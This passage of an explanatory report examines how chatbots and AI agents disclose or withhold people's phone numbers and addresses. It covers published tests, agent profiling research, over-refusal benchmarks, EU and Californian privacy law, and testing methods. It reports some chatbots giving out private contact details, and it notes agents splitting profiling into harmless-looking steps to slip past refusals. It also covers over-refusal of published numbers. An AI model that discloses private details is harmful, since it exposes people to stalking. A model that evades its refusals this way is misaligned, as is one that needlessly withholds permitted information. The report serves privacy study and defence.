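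In a January 2026 test for EPIC, Sherman asked four other chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI) whether they could provide someone's home address. All four declined, but his question didn't name anyone, so no chatbot could have given the address. The test shows that the four recognise a home address as something to withhold, but not that they would withhold a real one, and Grok might have passed it too.

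He then asked Gemini where else he could find someone's address, and it named four people-search sites and described several kinds of public records. ChatGPT described people-search services in general terms, warned that they are often out of date, and named ten data brokers only when he asked for a list. He prefers ChatGPT's answer because it adds a step. That step protects people only slightly, since it takes a few seconds and a search engine offers the same names. But Gemini had called protecting personal safety a core priority when it refused his first request, and its second answer made that refusal largely pointless.

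ChatGPT also offered to consider whether his reason was appropriate. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on illicit requests tells the model never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to help. That rule seems sensible for address requests too, because a stalker can falsely claim to be a cousin.

In May 2026, a Gizmodo journalist asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him one he had used for many years, taken from a 2016 records request that was online, and added that it couldn't verify whether the number was still active. When he asked for his address, it gave him an old home address from the same document. Under OpenAI's rule it should have declined both requests, because the details were private even though the document was online.

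The other four withheld his private number, even when he told Grok that it was a matter of life and death, told Claude that he had once been given the number and had forgotten it, and pressed Perplexity repeatedly. Only Grok pointed out that he seemed to be asking for his own number. A chatbot can't check whether a user is the number's owner, so it has good reason to treat the owner like anyone else, even though refusing him protects nobody.

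Perplexity's answer shows how hard it is to identify a safeguard from the outside. It withheld the phone number but gave his user name on the messaging app Signal, which also lets strangers write to him. In place of his email address, it displayed "[email protected]". Cloudflare, a company that helps deliver a large share of the world's websites, inserts exactly these words when a program copies a page that contains an email address. The journalist took them for censorship, and the result does look like an output filter, but Perplexity may have copied them from a page it had searched. If so, the website's safeguard hid his address, not one of Perplexity's own.

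Doctoral students at the University of Washington have also tested ChatGPT, using a professor as the subject. The notice from the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab contains no success rates, so until the students publish some, the test shows only what ChatGPT did in one person's case.

The table sets out what the three tests with reported results could measure.

| | Futurism, December 2025 | Sherman, January 2026 | Gizmodo, May 2026 |
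|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Grok | Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Grok, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini |
| Request | Addresses of 33 named people | A home address, with nobody named | The journalist's own phone number |
| Result | At least 10 current home addresses | All declined; Gemini then named people-search sites | ChatGPT gave an old number and address; the others withheld his private number |
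| Likely route | Live search, at least in part | None, because there was nothing to find | Live search for ChatGPT |
| Could the tester confirm an answer? | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the tests isolated recall. A tester would have to switch off the chatbot's web search to do that, and even then a correct email address might be a guess. The successful disclosures all seem to have involved pages that a chatbot could find during the conversation. This is reasonable evidence that current products get correct phone numbers and addresses more often from live search than from recall, but weaker evidence that recall is rare, because no one tested for it.

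The refusals are even harder to interpret. If a chatbot would have found the journalist's current number in 5 percent of attempts, refusing changes the outcome in only one case out of 20. Claude's reply mentioned privacy, so it had at least recognised the kind of request. But no one outside the company knows whether the model had a number to withhold.

Most of the testers also reported one conversation per product. A chatbot that gives out a number half the time will refuse half of those who ask once, so a single refusal is weak evidence of reliable protection, while a single disclosure proves that the safeguard can fail. The published tests are therefore better at finding failures than at ranking chatbots. Grok gave out addresses in December and withheld a phone number in May, but this does not show that xAI had fixed the problem, because the second test covered one person and a different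 kind of contact detail. The developers have also released newer models since then.

### Agents that compile whole profiles

Instead of questioning a chatbot, a stranger can have an agent run the searches and combine the results. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one in *Profiling for Pennies* to audit how much a stranger could learn about someone from public pages.

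The agent starts with a person's full name and employer or university. It searches the web, filters out irrelevant pages and reconciles conflicting sources. It compiled profiles in under ten minutes for less than $3. More than 90 percent of the facts in them were correct, and the agent outperformed human analysts. A data broker's report costs about the same, but an agent can also investigate people whom no broker lists.

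Chen and colleagues divide what the agent finds into three layers. The first contains details that a page states outright, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The second contains facts that a model infers from a single text, such as a writer's age and city. The third contains facts that the agent can find only by combining several sources. In one example, an anonymous user posts about a first paper at a security conference, and another post by the same user shows a city with only one university. The conference's list of accepted papers then reveals the user's name. This matters for contact details because an email address is usually easy to find once the agent has a name and a university.

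The 90 percent figure is the accuracy of the facts that the agent reported, not the share of people whose phone number it found. A profile of correct details about someone's education would score well without containing a phone number. The study is therefore better evidence that agents make profiling cheap than of how often they expose contact details.

The researchers argue that those who study memorization are wrong to assume the danger ends once a model has unlearned someone's data. The tests of Grok and ChatGPT support this argument. Refusals are also poorly suited to agents. A model can learn to decline a request for a private phone number, but an agent may break the task into steps that each look like ordinary research, such as reading a conference programme or merging two lists. The researchers also tested three kinds of defence: instructions that tell the model to protect privacy,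 text on people's own pages meant to confuse an agent, and changes by publishers that make it harder to link one page to another.

Chen and colleagues also reviewed ten large social media platforms with built-in AI features. Half explicitly use people's posts as material for AI answers. In some recent incidents, AI search tools still displayed phone numbers after users had deleted the original posts. The researchers attribute this to large models' memory, but a saved copy in a search index would have the same effect, and models rarely memorize a number from one post. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, but some did not reply, and only one indicated that it intended to address the issue.

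### Refusing to give out published numbers

A chatbot could pass the tests described so far by refusing all requests for contact details. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for unnecessary refusals, but these cover phone numbers only indirectly.

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, in ten groups of 25. One group asks for public information about well-known people and organisations, and another asks for private details of fictional characters, who have no privacy to protect. A model that refuses these questions is probably responding to certain words rather than to whether the answer could hurt anyone.

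With 25 questions, each refusal changes a group's score by four percentage points. A model that answers all 25 could still refuse up to 11 percent of similar questions, because a model with that refusal rate would answer all 25 about one time in 20 (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). XSTest can therefore detect a model that refuses far too often, but it may miss one that refuses one patient in 20.

OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts written by language models. Privacy is one of its ten categories. In its tests, models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This suggests that many developers had made their models more cautious in general without making them much better at telling the two apart.

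Neither benchmark measures how often a chatbot withholds a number that its owner published in order to be reached. The only evidence is scattered observations. For example, four chatbots would not say who owned the number Gizmodo's journalist shares freely, which may have been because they were too cautious or because they lacked the information.

A developer also can't judge from two error rates alone whether its chatbot is too cautious, because that depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Two invented chatbots can illustrate this, under the earlier assumption that one harmful disclosure does 99 times as much harm as one useful call does good. The first refuses every request for a number. The second gives out all published numbers and wrongly gives out private numbers in 10 percent of requests for them.

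If users ask for published and private numbers equally often, the first chatbot loses one useful call for each pair of requests. The second causes expected harm equal to 9.9 calls (0.1 × 99), so refusing everything is better. If users make 1,000 requests for published numbers for each request for a private one, the first chatbot loses 1,000 calls, while the second's expected harm is still 9.9. The second chatbot's loss is now about 100 times smaller than the first's, although its error rates haven't changed.

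For phone numbers, the real mix is probably closer to the second case, since people look up shops, clinics and offices all the time. Developers could check this in their logs. Requests for a named private person's home address are different, because few people publish their address so that strangers can visit. Refusing nearly all of those requests would be only a small inconvenience to users and would have prevented the worst of what Futurism found.

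## What regulators have found and what a removal request achieves

Someone whose phone number a chatbot gives out can ask the developer to remove it, and the developer may have a legal duty to respond. European privacy law covers information that is already public, though California's mostly does not. Press reports have wrongly said that neither does.

### Public details under European and Californian law

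The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. If Tilda Brackenmoor, the invented planning officer, lived in the EU, the regulation would cover her direct line, even though the county lists it on a public page. The GDPR has no general exemption for public information. Its exception for details that people have "manifestly made public" only lifts an extra ban on using sensitive data, such as facts about someone's health or religion.

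A developer therefore needs a legal basis for training on her number. Most rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require her consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. But the developer must also need the data for that purpose, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its interest.

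Public availability matters mainly for that last condition, as one sign of what people could reasonably expect. Other signs are the website's privacy settings and whether people know their details are online. By that standard, someone who once posted a phone number in a forum to sell a bicycle has a good case.

Developers may find it harder to show that they need contact details, because masking some of them in the open dataset Dolma did not measurably harm the models trained on it. A developer could still argue that removing them thoroughly might harm a model.

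People can also object to the use of their data on grounds based on their particular situation. The developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has very strong grounds, while Brackenmoor's are weaker because the county published her phone number so that residents could call her.

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), by contrast, excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information that other people pass on, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. If Brackenmoor lived in California, the copies of her number on the staff page, in the conference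 programme and in her neighbour's forum post would probably all fall outside the law. The law would still cover a stolen customer list that hackers had posted, because nobody made it public lawfully.

The CCPA's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person asking, so it does not cover a phone number that a developer copied from a web page.

In 2024 California amended its Consumer Privacy Act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. The act still excludes public information, so the amendment does little for someone whose number came from an ordinary web page. It could help a user who typed a private number into a chatbot if the developer then trained on the conversation. The amendment doesn't specify whether the developer must retrain the model, use approximate unlearning or filter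 the answers.

Sherman writes that in public statements, dealings with government and lawsuits, the major US developers have consistently claimed a right to train on anything they could call "publicly available". They have a good case under California privacy law.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

California's amendment answers whether a model's weights can legally count as containing personal data, which European regulators still dispute. If the weights count as containing Brackenmoor's number, she can make demands about the model itself; otherwise, she can make them only about the training data and the chatbot's answers.

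The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. Training splits text into tokens, so the model contains only fragments of a name such as "Mia Müller" and the relationships between them. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they serve to identify a particular person or a person's property. According to the paper, tokens and weights have no such function.

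The paper says that attackers can sometimes extract training text, but that this probably doesn't change the legal position. The court counts only ways of identifying someone that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, time and a copy of the training data to tell real details from invented ones, and may break German law by getting around a developer's safeguards.

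The argument that a model contains no personal data because its tokens mean nothing separately is weak for phone numbers. A file on a hard disk also consists of fragments that mean nothing separately, but it contains a phone number if a program can put the digits in order. A model that writes 555-0142 whenever someone asks for Brackenmoor's line contains the number in much the same way.

The argument about effort is better, but whether it holds depends on the attack. According to the paper, the $200 cost of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT left out the researchers' time, their expertise and the text they needed to check the results. But a resident who asks a chatbot for Brackenmoor's number needs none of that and can check the answer by calling the number.

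Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) calls the Hamburg finding controversial, but Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023. When it opened a consultation on AI models, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), instead emphasized that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

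### The EDPB's test

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024, five months after the Hamburg paper, and rejected a single answer for all models. National authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. A model qualifies only if both of these are insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
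- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether intentionally or not.

Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model designed to use personal data from its training to answer questions about particular people can't be anonymous.

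Because the test applies to each person, a low average rate of extraction isn't enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million people's phone numbers, and the model gives one person's number 66 percent of the time but never gives anyone else's. The average rate is 0.66 in a million, but the model still fails. GPT-J would presumably fail too, given the real Enron addresses it wrote. The mGPT models are harder to judge, because they showed almost no real recall. The EDPB also counts personal data that a model infers, even if the data is inaccurate, so a developer can't pass just by showing that its model guessed the correct answers.

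The opinion lists the evidence that authorities may examine. A developer should be able to show how it chose its sources, what it filtered out before training and whether it used a technique such as differential privacy. It should also have records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. Testers could try to make the model repeat training text, or try to work out whether a particular text was in the training data.

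A good result is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. ChatGPT, for instance, withstood older attacks, but in 2023 researchers found a new one that worked. If an authority can't confirm from the records that the developer's measures were effective, it may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

Refusals and output filters protect personal details less than changes to the training data do. The EDPB notes that such measures can make details harder to obtain through queries without affecting what someone with direct access to the model can extract. Anyone can have that access if the model is open.

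The two views also have different consequences for companies that use someone else's model. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection holds that unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that deploys a model containing personal data should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation.

The dispute matters less to someone who just wants the calls to stop, because the Hamburg paper also says that people can demand access, correction and, where applicable, erasure for a chatbot's input and output. It gives the example of a library card number, which is personal data for anyone who can link it to the cardholder. By the same reasoning, the Spanish engineer's phone number could be his personal data even when Gemini presented it as a pharmacy's.

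### Complaints and decisions about ChatGPT

The best-known European complaints about chatbots' answers concern false statements, not public phone numbers. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed the first in April 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that a public figure asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly got a wrong answer. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also block everything else about him. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart.

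The second complaint went to the Norwegian authority in March 2025. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the answer also accused him of trying to kill his third child.

Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision by December 2026. Both matter for contact details because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A chatbot that presents a private person's number as a clinic's gives false information about that number, and the owner may have a screenshot to prove it. If regulators accept blocking all answers about someone as a substitute for correcting one fact, they will probably also accept a filter for a phone number, since it blocks far less.

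The Italian authority reached a decision, but a court annulled it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly. The authority also faulted OpenAI's age checks and its handling of a March 2023 data breach, and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

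The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and that the authority later removed it from its website. The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The forum wrote the next day that the ruling overturned the decision's substance, but the court's full reasoning, released in May, rests almost entirely on a procedural point (PPC Land, 2026).

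According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Italian authority had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as the main establishment in February 2024, almost nine months before the Italian decision. The Italian authority argued that the violations predated this recognition, but the court held that it should have handed over the case as soon as the Irish company gained that status.

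The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. Unless a higher court reverses the ruling, someone who wants a phone number removed can't cite the Italian decision as a precedent.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has often influenced developers through talks. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of this supervision. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. This protects phone numbers in private messages, including those of people who don't use an agent, but not numbers on public pages.

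### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It included a narrower definition of personal data and rules that would make it easier to train AI models on such data. The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the new definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A public phone number would therefore still be personal data if someone could link it to its owner.

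The member states want to allow companies to train AI models on personal data under legitimate interest. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep their right to object. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would automatically make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, and that the right to object isn't a real addition because it already applies.

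That criticism is persuasive on one point. At present a developer must show that its interest outweighs Brackenmoor's, but if noyb reads the text correctly, the developer's interest would outweigh hers by default and she would have to object. To do that, she would have to find out that the developer had her number. But noyb is campaigning against the change, and its account isn't reliable in every detail. It names Germany as a supporter, while Rudl reports that Germany voted against the position, along with Austria and Estonia.

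None of this is law yet, so the existing GDPR still applies as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that.

### What developers offer someone who asks

Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a request for correction or erasure, and can take two more months if the request is complex. Developers have their own procedures for handling these requests.

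OpenAI has an online privacy portal. The company's privacy policy says it may be unable to correct a false statement about someone because of how its models work. The person can then ask OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output, but this offer doesn't include a promise to change the model's weights.

Google accepts legal removal requests and requests to correct false personal details in Gemini's answers. It also has a separate tool for requesting the removal of search results that show someone's phone number, email address or home address. Removing a search result leaves the page online and doesn't change what Gemini memorized in training. The Reddit user who blamed "Google's AI" for weeks of unwanted calls said they got no reply to a legal removal request.

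Anthropic takes requests by email. It says it will make a reasonable effort to correct false personal information in Claude's answers, but warns that this may not be technically feasible.

The three offers are similar in practice. None of the companies publicly commits to retraining a model for one person or to proving that a phone number is gone from the weights. Given the limits of approximate unlearning, a promise to block the number would be easier to keep and check than a promise to remove it.

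Someone who sends a request should include the exact number, a screenshot and the question that produced the answer.

The table shows what each kind of removal changes, assuming that it works as intended.

| Removal | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The website deletes the number | Later crawls and live searches of that page | Trained models, and copies on other sites |
| A search engine drops the page | Live searches that use that engine | The page and the weights |
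| The developer scrubs its training data | What future models can recall | Current models and live search |
| The developer unlearns the number | What the current model can recall | Live search, and copies of the model that people have downloaded |
| The developer filters its chatbot's answers | That chatbot's answers, whether the number comes from recall, live search or invention | The weights, and other companies' chatbots |

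Of these, only a filter would work for the Spanish engineer without anyone having to trace where the number came from. He would need separate filters from Google and OpenAI. Brackenmoor could start with the conference organisers and the forum, but she probably wants the county to keep her number online.

### Data brokers and California's deletion portal

A chatbot can get home addresses from data brokers if its developer buys their records for training, or if the chatbot finds their pages by live search, as Grok did in at least some of Futurism's tests.

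California requires data brokers to register with the state and report whether they have sold personal information to developers of generative AI or shared it with them. Of 578 brokers, 31 (about 5 percent) reported doing so. The figure relies on the brokers' own reports and doesn't show how many people were affected, since one large broker may hold records on most adults in the country. The figure also excludes developers that copy brokers' public pages without paying. OpenAI's policy of leaving brokers' websites out of its training data wouldn't apply to records bought from a broker.

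California runs a portal where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their information with a single request. It opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests that August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days. The portal goes further than the CCPA's right to deletion because it covers information that brokers collected from sources other than the resident.

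When a broker deletes an address, that can stop a chatbot from finding it on the broker's page, but it can't remove the address from a model that has already trained on it. The effect on search probably matters more, since the home addresses that testers obtained seem to have come largely from live search. But the portal, like the CCPA, lets brokers keep publicly available information, including details from government records, which are the source of many home addresses.

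## How to test whether a model's disclosures are harmful

Authorities may examine a developer's test results under the EDPB's opinion, but developers have no agreed way to test whether a model discloses contact details. Completion tests measure recall in older open models. Journalists have tested chatbots on a handful of people, mostly without checking whether the same chatbot withholds a clinic's number. A more informative test would use real and invented subjects, compare them with a control group, and count useful phone numbers withheld as well as private ones given out.

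### Whose details to ask for

If a volunteer knows where their contact details appear online, testers can check every answer the model gives about that volunteer. Before the test, each volunteer lists their current and old phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, along with the pages that show each one and whether strangers may use it. Testers then use the volunteer's wishes to decide which disclosures count as unwanted.

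People may be reluctant to share the details that worry them most. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes LMP2, a browser tool that lets people check what a model links to their name. In a survey of 155 EU residents, phone numbers were among the details people were most concerned a model might produce. But *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 303 participants used the tool and could pick from 50 features, fewer than 3 percent chose to test their phone number. Most preferred traits such as hair colour. Researchers should therefore recruit people specifically to test contact details, although someone hiding from an abuser is unlikely to sign up even then.

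Developers can test with invented people instead of real ones by writing pages about them and adding a known number of copies to the training data, as the makers of the Hubble models did. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) describes invented people with phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. One example record has an address at a real email provider and a phone number in an ordinary mobile format, so either could belong to a real person. For phone numbers, researchers can avoid this by using ones reserved for fiction, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in the United States. That range has only 100 possible endings, so a model that has learned the pattern will guess the right one about once in 100 attempts.

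The test should also include requests for the contact details of clinics, shops, public offices and reporters who want people to call them. Otherwise, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score. The test should include small organisations too, because a chatbot that easily finds a large bank's number may fail to find a village clinic's.

### Varying the request

Testers should ask for each detail with live search off and on, to see how many correct answers depend on search. Staufer and colleagues point out that search results change, so the same question may get a different answer a week later. They recommend recording the model's version, the settings and the time of each answer.

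Testers should also vary the stated purpose of the request, since users can lie about it. They might give no reason, a plausible one such as having lost touch with the person, or a clearly worrying one.

The account may also affect the answer, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants questioned ChatGPT and Gemini from their own accounts and reported their memory settings. In a test of contact details, volunteers shouldn't ask about themselves from their own accounts. The chatbot may repeat a phone number that a volunteer typed in an earlier conversation, so the testers wouldn't learn whether a stranger could get it.

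Finally, testers should end some conversations after one question and continue others through a fixed series of follow-up messages. Two search settings, three purposes and two conversation lengths make 12 conditions. Testers should decide in advance which comparison matters most, because one of the 12 sets of results may look alarming by chance.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

Testers need a control group of similar details that nobody has published to estimate how many correct answers are lucky guesses. For a volunteer whose work address is online, the control could be a colleague's address that follows the same pattern but has never appeared online. For invented people, the developer can create twice as many as it needs and leave a random half out of the training data.

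Luo and colleagues used details missing from the training data as controls. Such controls are sufficient for a model without live search, but a chatbot with search could find the details online. Even a newly issued phone number may have had an earlier owner whose old listings are still on the web, so testers should check for such listings before using the number.

The measure is

excess disclosure = (correct answers ÷ requests, for published details) − (correct answers ÷ requests, for matched unpublished details).

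Suppose testers make one request for each of 1,600 details with live search off and get these invented results:

| | Published | Never published | Excess disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 72 of 400 (18%) | 52 of 400 (13%) | 5 points |
| Phone numbers | 14 of 400 (3.5%) | 0 of 400 (0%) | 3.5 points |

The chatbot gives out email addresses five times as often as phone numbers, but it would probably have guessed most of those addresses without having seen them. The margin of error for the email result is about 5 points, so the true excess over guessing could be close to zero. The phone number result is smaller but more convincing, because its margin of error is only about 1.8 points.

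Now suppose that with live search on, the chatbot gives 124 of the 400 published phone numbers (31 percent) and still none of the unpublished ones. Search has then added 27.5 percentage points, and scrubbing the training data could remove at most the other 3.5.

Testers should also report the rates before subtraction, because a correct guess exposes someone's contact details too. The subtraction estimates how much publication added to the risk, which helps a developer choose a remedy, but it doesn't measure all the harm.

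### What zero disclosures can show

Suppose a chatbot gives out no private details in 300 trials. If the true disclosure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5 percent of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If a model discloses nothing in about 300 trials, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the disclosure rate is below about 1 percent for similar people and requests. A rate just under 1 percent would still mean almost 10,000 disclosures in a million requests. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a disclosure.

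Asking about the same person repeatedly adds much less information than asking about new people. If the 300 trials consist of 30 requests about each of ten people, and the chatbot always treats the same person the same way, the testers have observed only ten cases and the upper limit is 26 percent.

The sample can also miss a person whose number the chatbot gives out every time, and one such person is enough to fail the EDPB's test. If one in every 1,000 people is affected this way, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them 74 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). To find them, a developer can search the training data for contact details that appear unusually often and test those.

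### Scoring the answers

Outdated, wrongly attributed and invented phone numbers can all lead people to call the wrong person. A test that counts only correct disclosures as harmful will score these errors as privacy successes, so testers should count each kind separately.

Testers should remove spaces and punctuation, then count only exact matches, because a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else. They can compare answers with the volunteers' lists and with public pages, but they shouldn't call unfamiliar numbers to find out who picks up. If they can't identify the owner, they should record the owner as unknown.

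The next table shows invented results for two chatbots, each with 500 requests for private numbers and 500 for numbers whose owners want calls.

| Answer | Private, chatbot A | Private, chatbot B | Wants calls, chatbot A | Wants calls, chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and current | 5 | 20 | 180 | 440 |
| Outdated | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Someone else's number | 15 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Invented or owner unknown | 25 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
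| Declined | 450 | 465 | 250 | 35 |

Which model looks better depends on which errors testers count. Model A's rate of giving out current private numbers is 1 percent, compared with 4 percent for model B, but A withholds half of the numbers whose owners want calls, while B withholds 7 percent. Neither measure includes numbers that are invented, unidentified or someone else's, of which A gives 100 and B gives 15.

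B is probably the better chatbot if the private numbers are old office lines, but if they belong to people hiding from abusers, its 15 extra disclosures could easily outweigh everything else in the table. Testers should publish the full counts along with any combined score, so others can apply their own weights.

### Tools that let people check their own details

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets people check whether a model might reveal their personal details. The user supplies some of their own details and checks the probability the model assigns to another. The researchers tested this on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, using the names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people from the Pile. On average, the model assigned a higher probability to a person's true detail than to one taken at random from someone else.

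This comparison is a weak control because the model could prefer the true detail without having memorized it. Someone else's email address usually doesn't contain the name of the person in the prompt, and a random phone number probably has the wrong area code for the postal address given there. Kim and colleagues also collected the details automatically and acknowledge that some may be linked to the wrong person, which couldn't happen if volunteers checked their own details.

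With five hand-written prompts, the model reproduced exact phone numbers 0.0047 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues then used the model's weights and 128 additional examples to optimise a prompt, which raised the rate to 1.3 percent. A commercial chatbot's developer can do this but its users can't, so a person who tries ProPILE and gets no disclosure hasn't tested the worst case. Kim and colleagues also point out that even a small probability of disclosure matters when many people try. If 10,000 people each make ten attempts and each attempt has a 0.01 percent chance of success, about ten attempts will succeed.

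*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) ranks a true fact against alternatives by the probability the model gives each one, so it requires access to those probabilities. LMP2 adapts this method to work with closed chatbots. It instead gives the model the first two characters of the true answer, mixes in 20 random alternatives, and looks for answers that recur across different wordings.

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The invented names were a useful control and helped reveal that many models confidently give "+1", the US and Canadian country code, when asked for a phone number. But in the test on famous people, the scoring rule accepted answers that were merely similar to the true one, which makes sense for job titles but not for phone numbers. This rule may help explain why phone numbers were among the most accurate features for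 Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok-3 but among the least accurate for GPT-4o.

### Benchmarks for judging when to share

Several benchmarks use contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. ConfAIde (2024) uses invented scenarios to test whether a model respects those norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that models tested on ConfAIde often disclose information that the context forbids.

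PrivacyLens, also from 2024, goes further by testing agents. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), PrivacyLens's 493 scenarios draw on privacy regulations, surveys of ordinary people and earlier research. Each starts with values for the theory's five parameters, which the benchmark turns into a short story and then into a task for an agent, such as one that requires software tools. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions, and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question. A chatbot may therefore say that sharing a neighbour's number would be wrong, then include it in an email it drafts.

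Newer benchmarks cover more situations. CIMemories tests assistants that remember facts about their users, and IDP-Bench adds cases in which a piece of information concerns several people. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) extends this kind of test to images and also describes AgentDAM, which tests agents that browse the web. *Privacy Conductor* describes a benchmark in which agents work with a company's documents, and notes that larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem.

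These benchmarks generally put the private information in the model's input, so they test whether the model discloses it appropriately, not whether it can recall it from training. This makes them more relevant to live search, where the phone number is also in the input, as part of a fetched page. For example, a benchmark could include a forum thread in which someone sells a bicycle, and compare the model's answer to a buyer in the thread with its answer to someone who supplies only the seller's name. It still wouldn't measure how easily the model finds the thread.

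Testers also have to decide which answers are right. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises existing tools for using fixed norms taken from laws, surveys or their authors' judgement. Asking volunteers what they want done with their own numbers avoids part of this problem, but the paper also warns that individual preferences may miss privacy's collective side. For example, one employee may be happy to have a staff list online while a colleague on it is hiding from someone.

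*Privacy Conductor* reports that models' judgements about disclosures shift with small variations, so testers should use several versions of each scenario. Benign fine-tuning can break contextual privacy, according to *Privacy Collapse*. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service should therefore repeat the test instead of relying on the original developer's results.

### Looking for a number in the training data

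Researchers can search the training data of open models such as OLMo and Pythia to check whether a phone number was available for the model to memorize, but the search can't show whether the model memorized it. A public search tool for this data could also help strangers find people's phone numbers, so developers might limit searches for contact details to people who can prove the details are theirs.

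When a model's training data isn't public, researchers can try membership inference, which uses the model's output to estimate whether a particular text was in that data. Most methods rely on the model giving higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Researchers often report the chance that a method ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

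Luo and colleagues tested eight methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a given passage, using about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 languages. The scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. For the largest model, methods set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unseen passages correctly flagged only 1.3 to 1.7 percent of training passages. Tilda Brackenmoor, the invented planning officer, would therefore learn almost nothing from using such a method to check whether a model had trained on her address.

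Membership inference also does little to help identify memorized text. Al Sahili and colleagues had a GPT-Neo model write 20 possible endings for each training passage, then used various methods to choose the real one. The best methods did only slightly better than picking the most probable ending. They also cite research showing that texts vulnerable to membership inference aren't necessarily the ones a model will reproduce.

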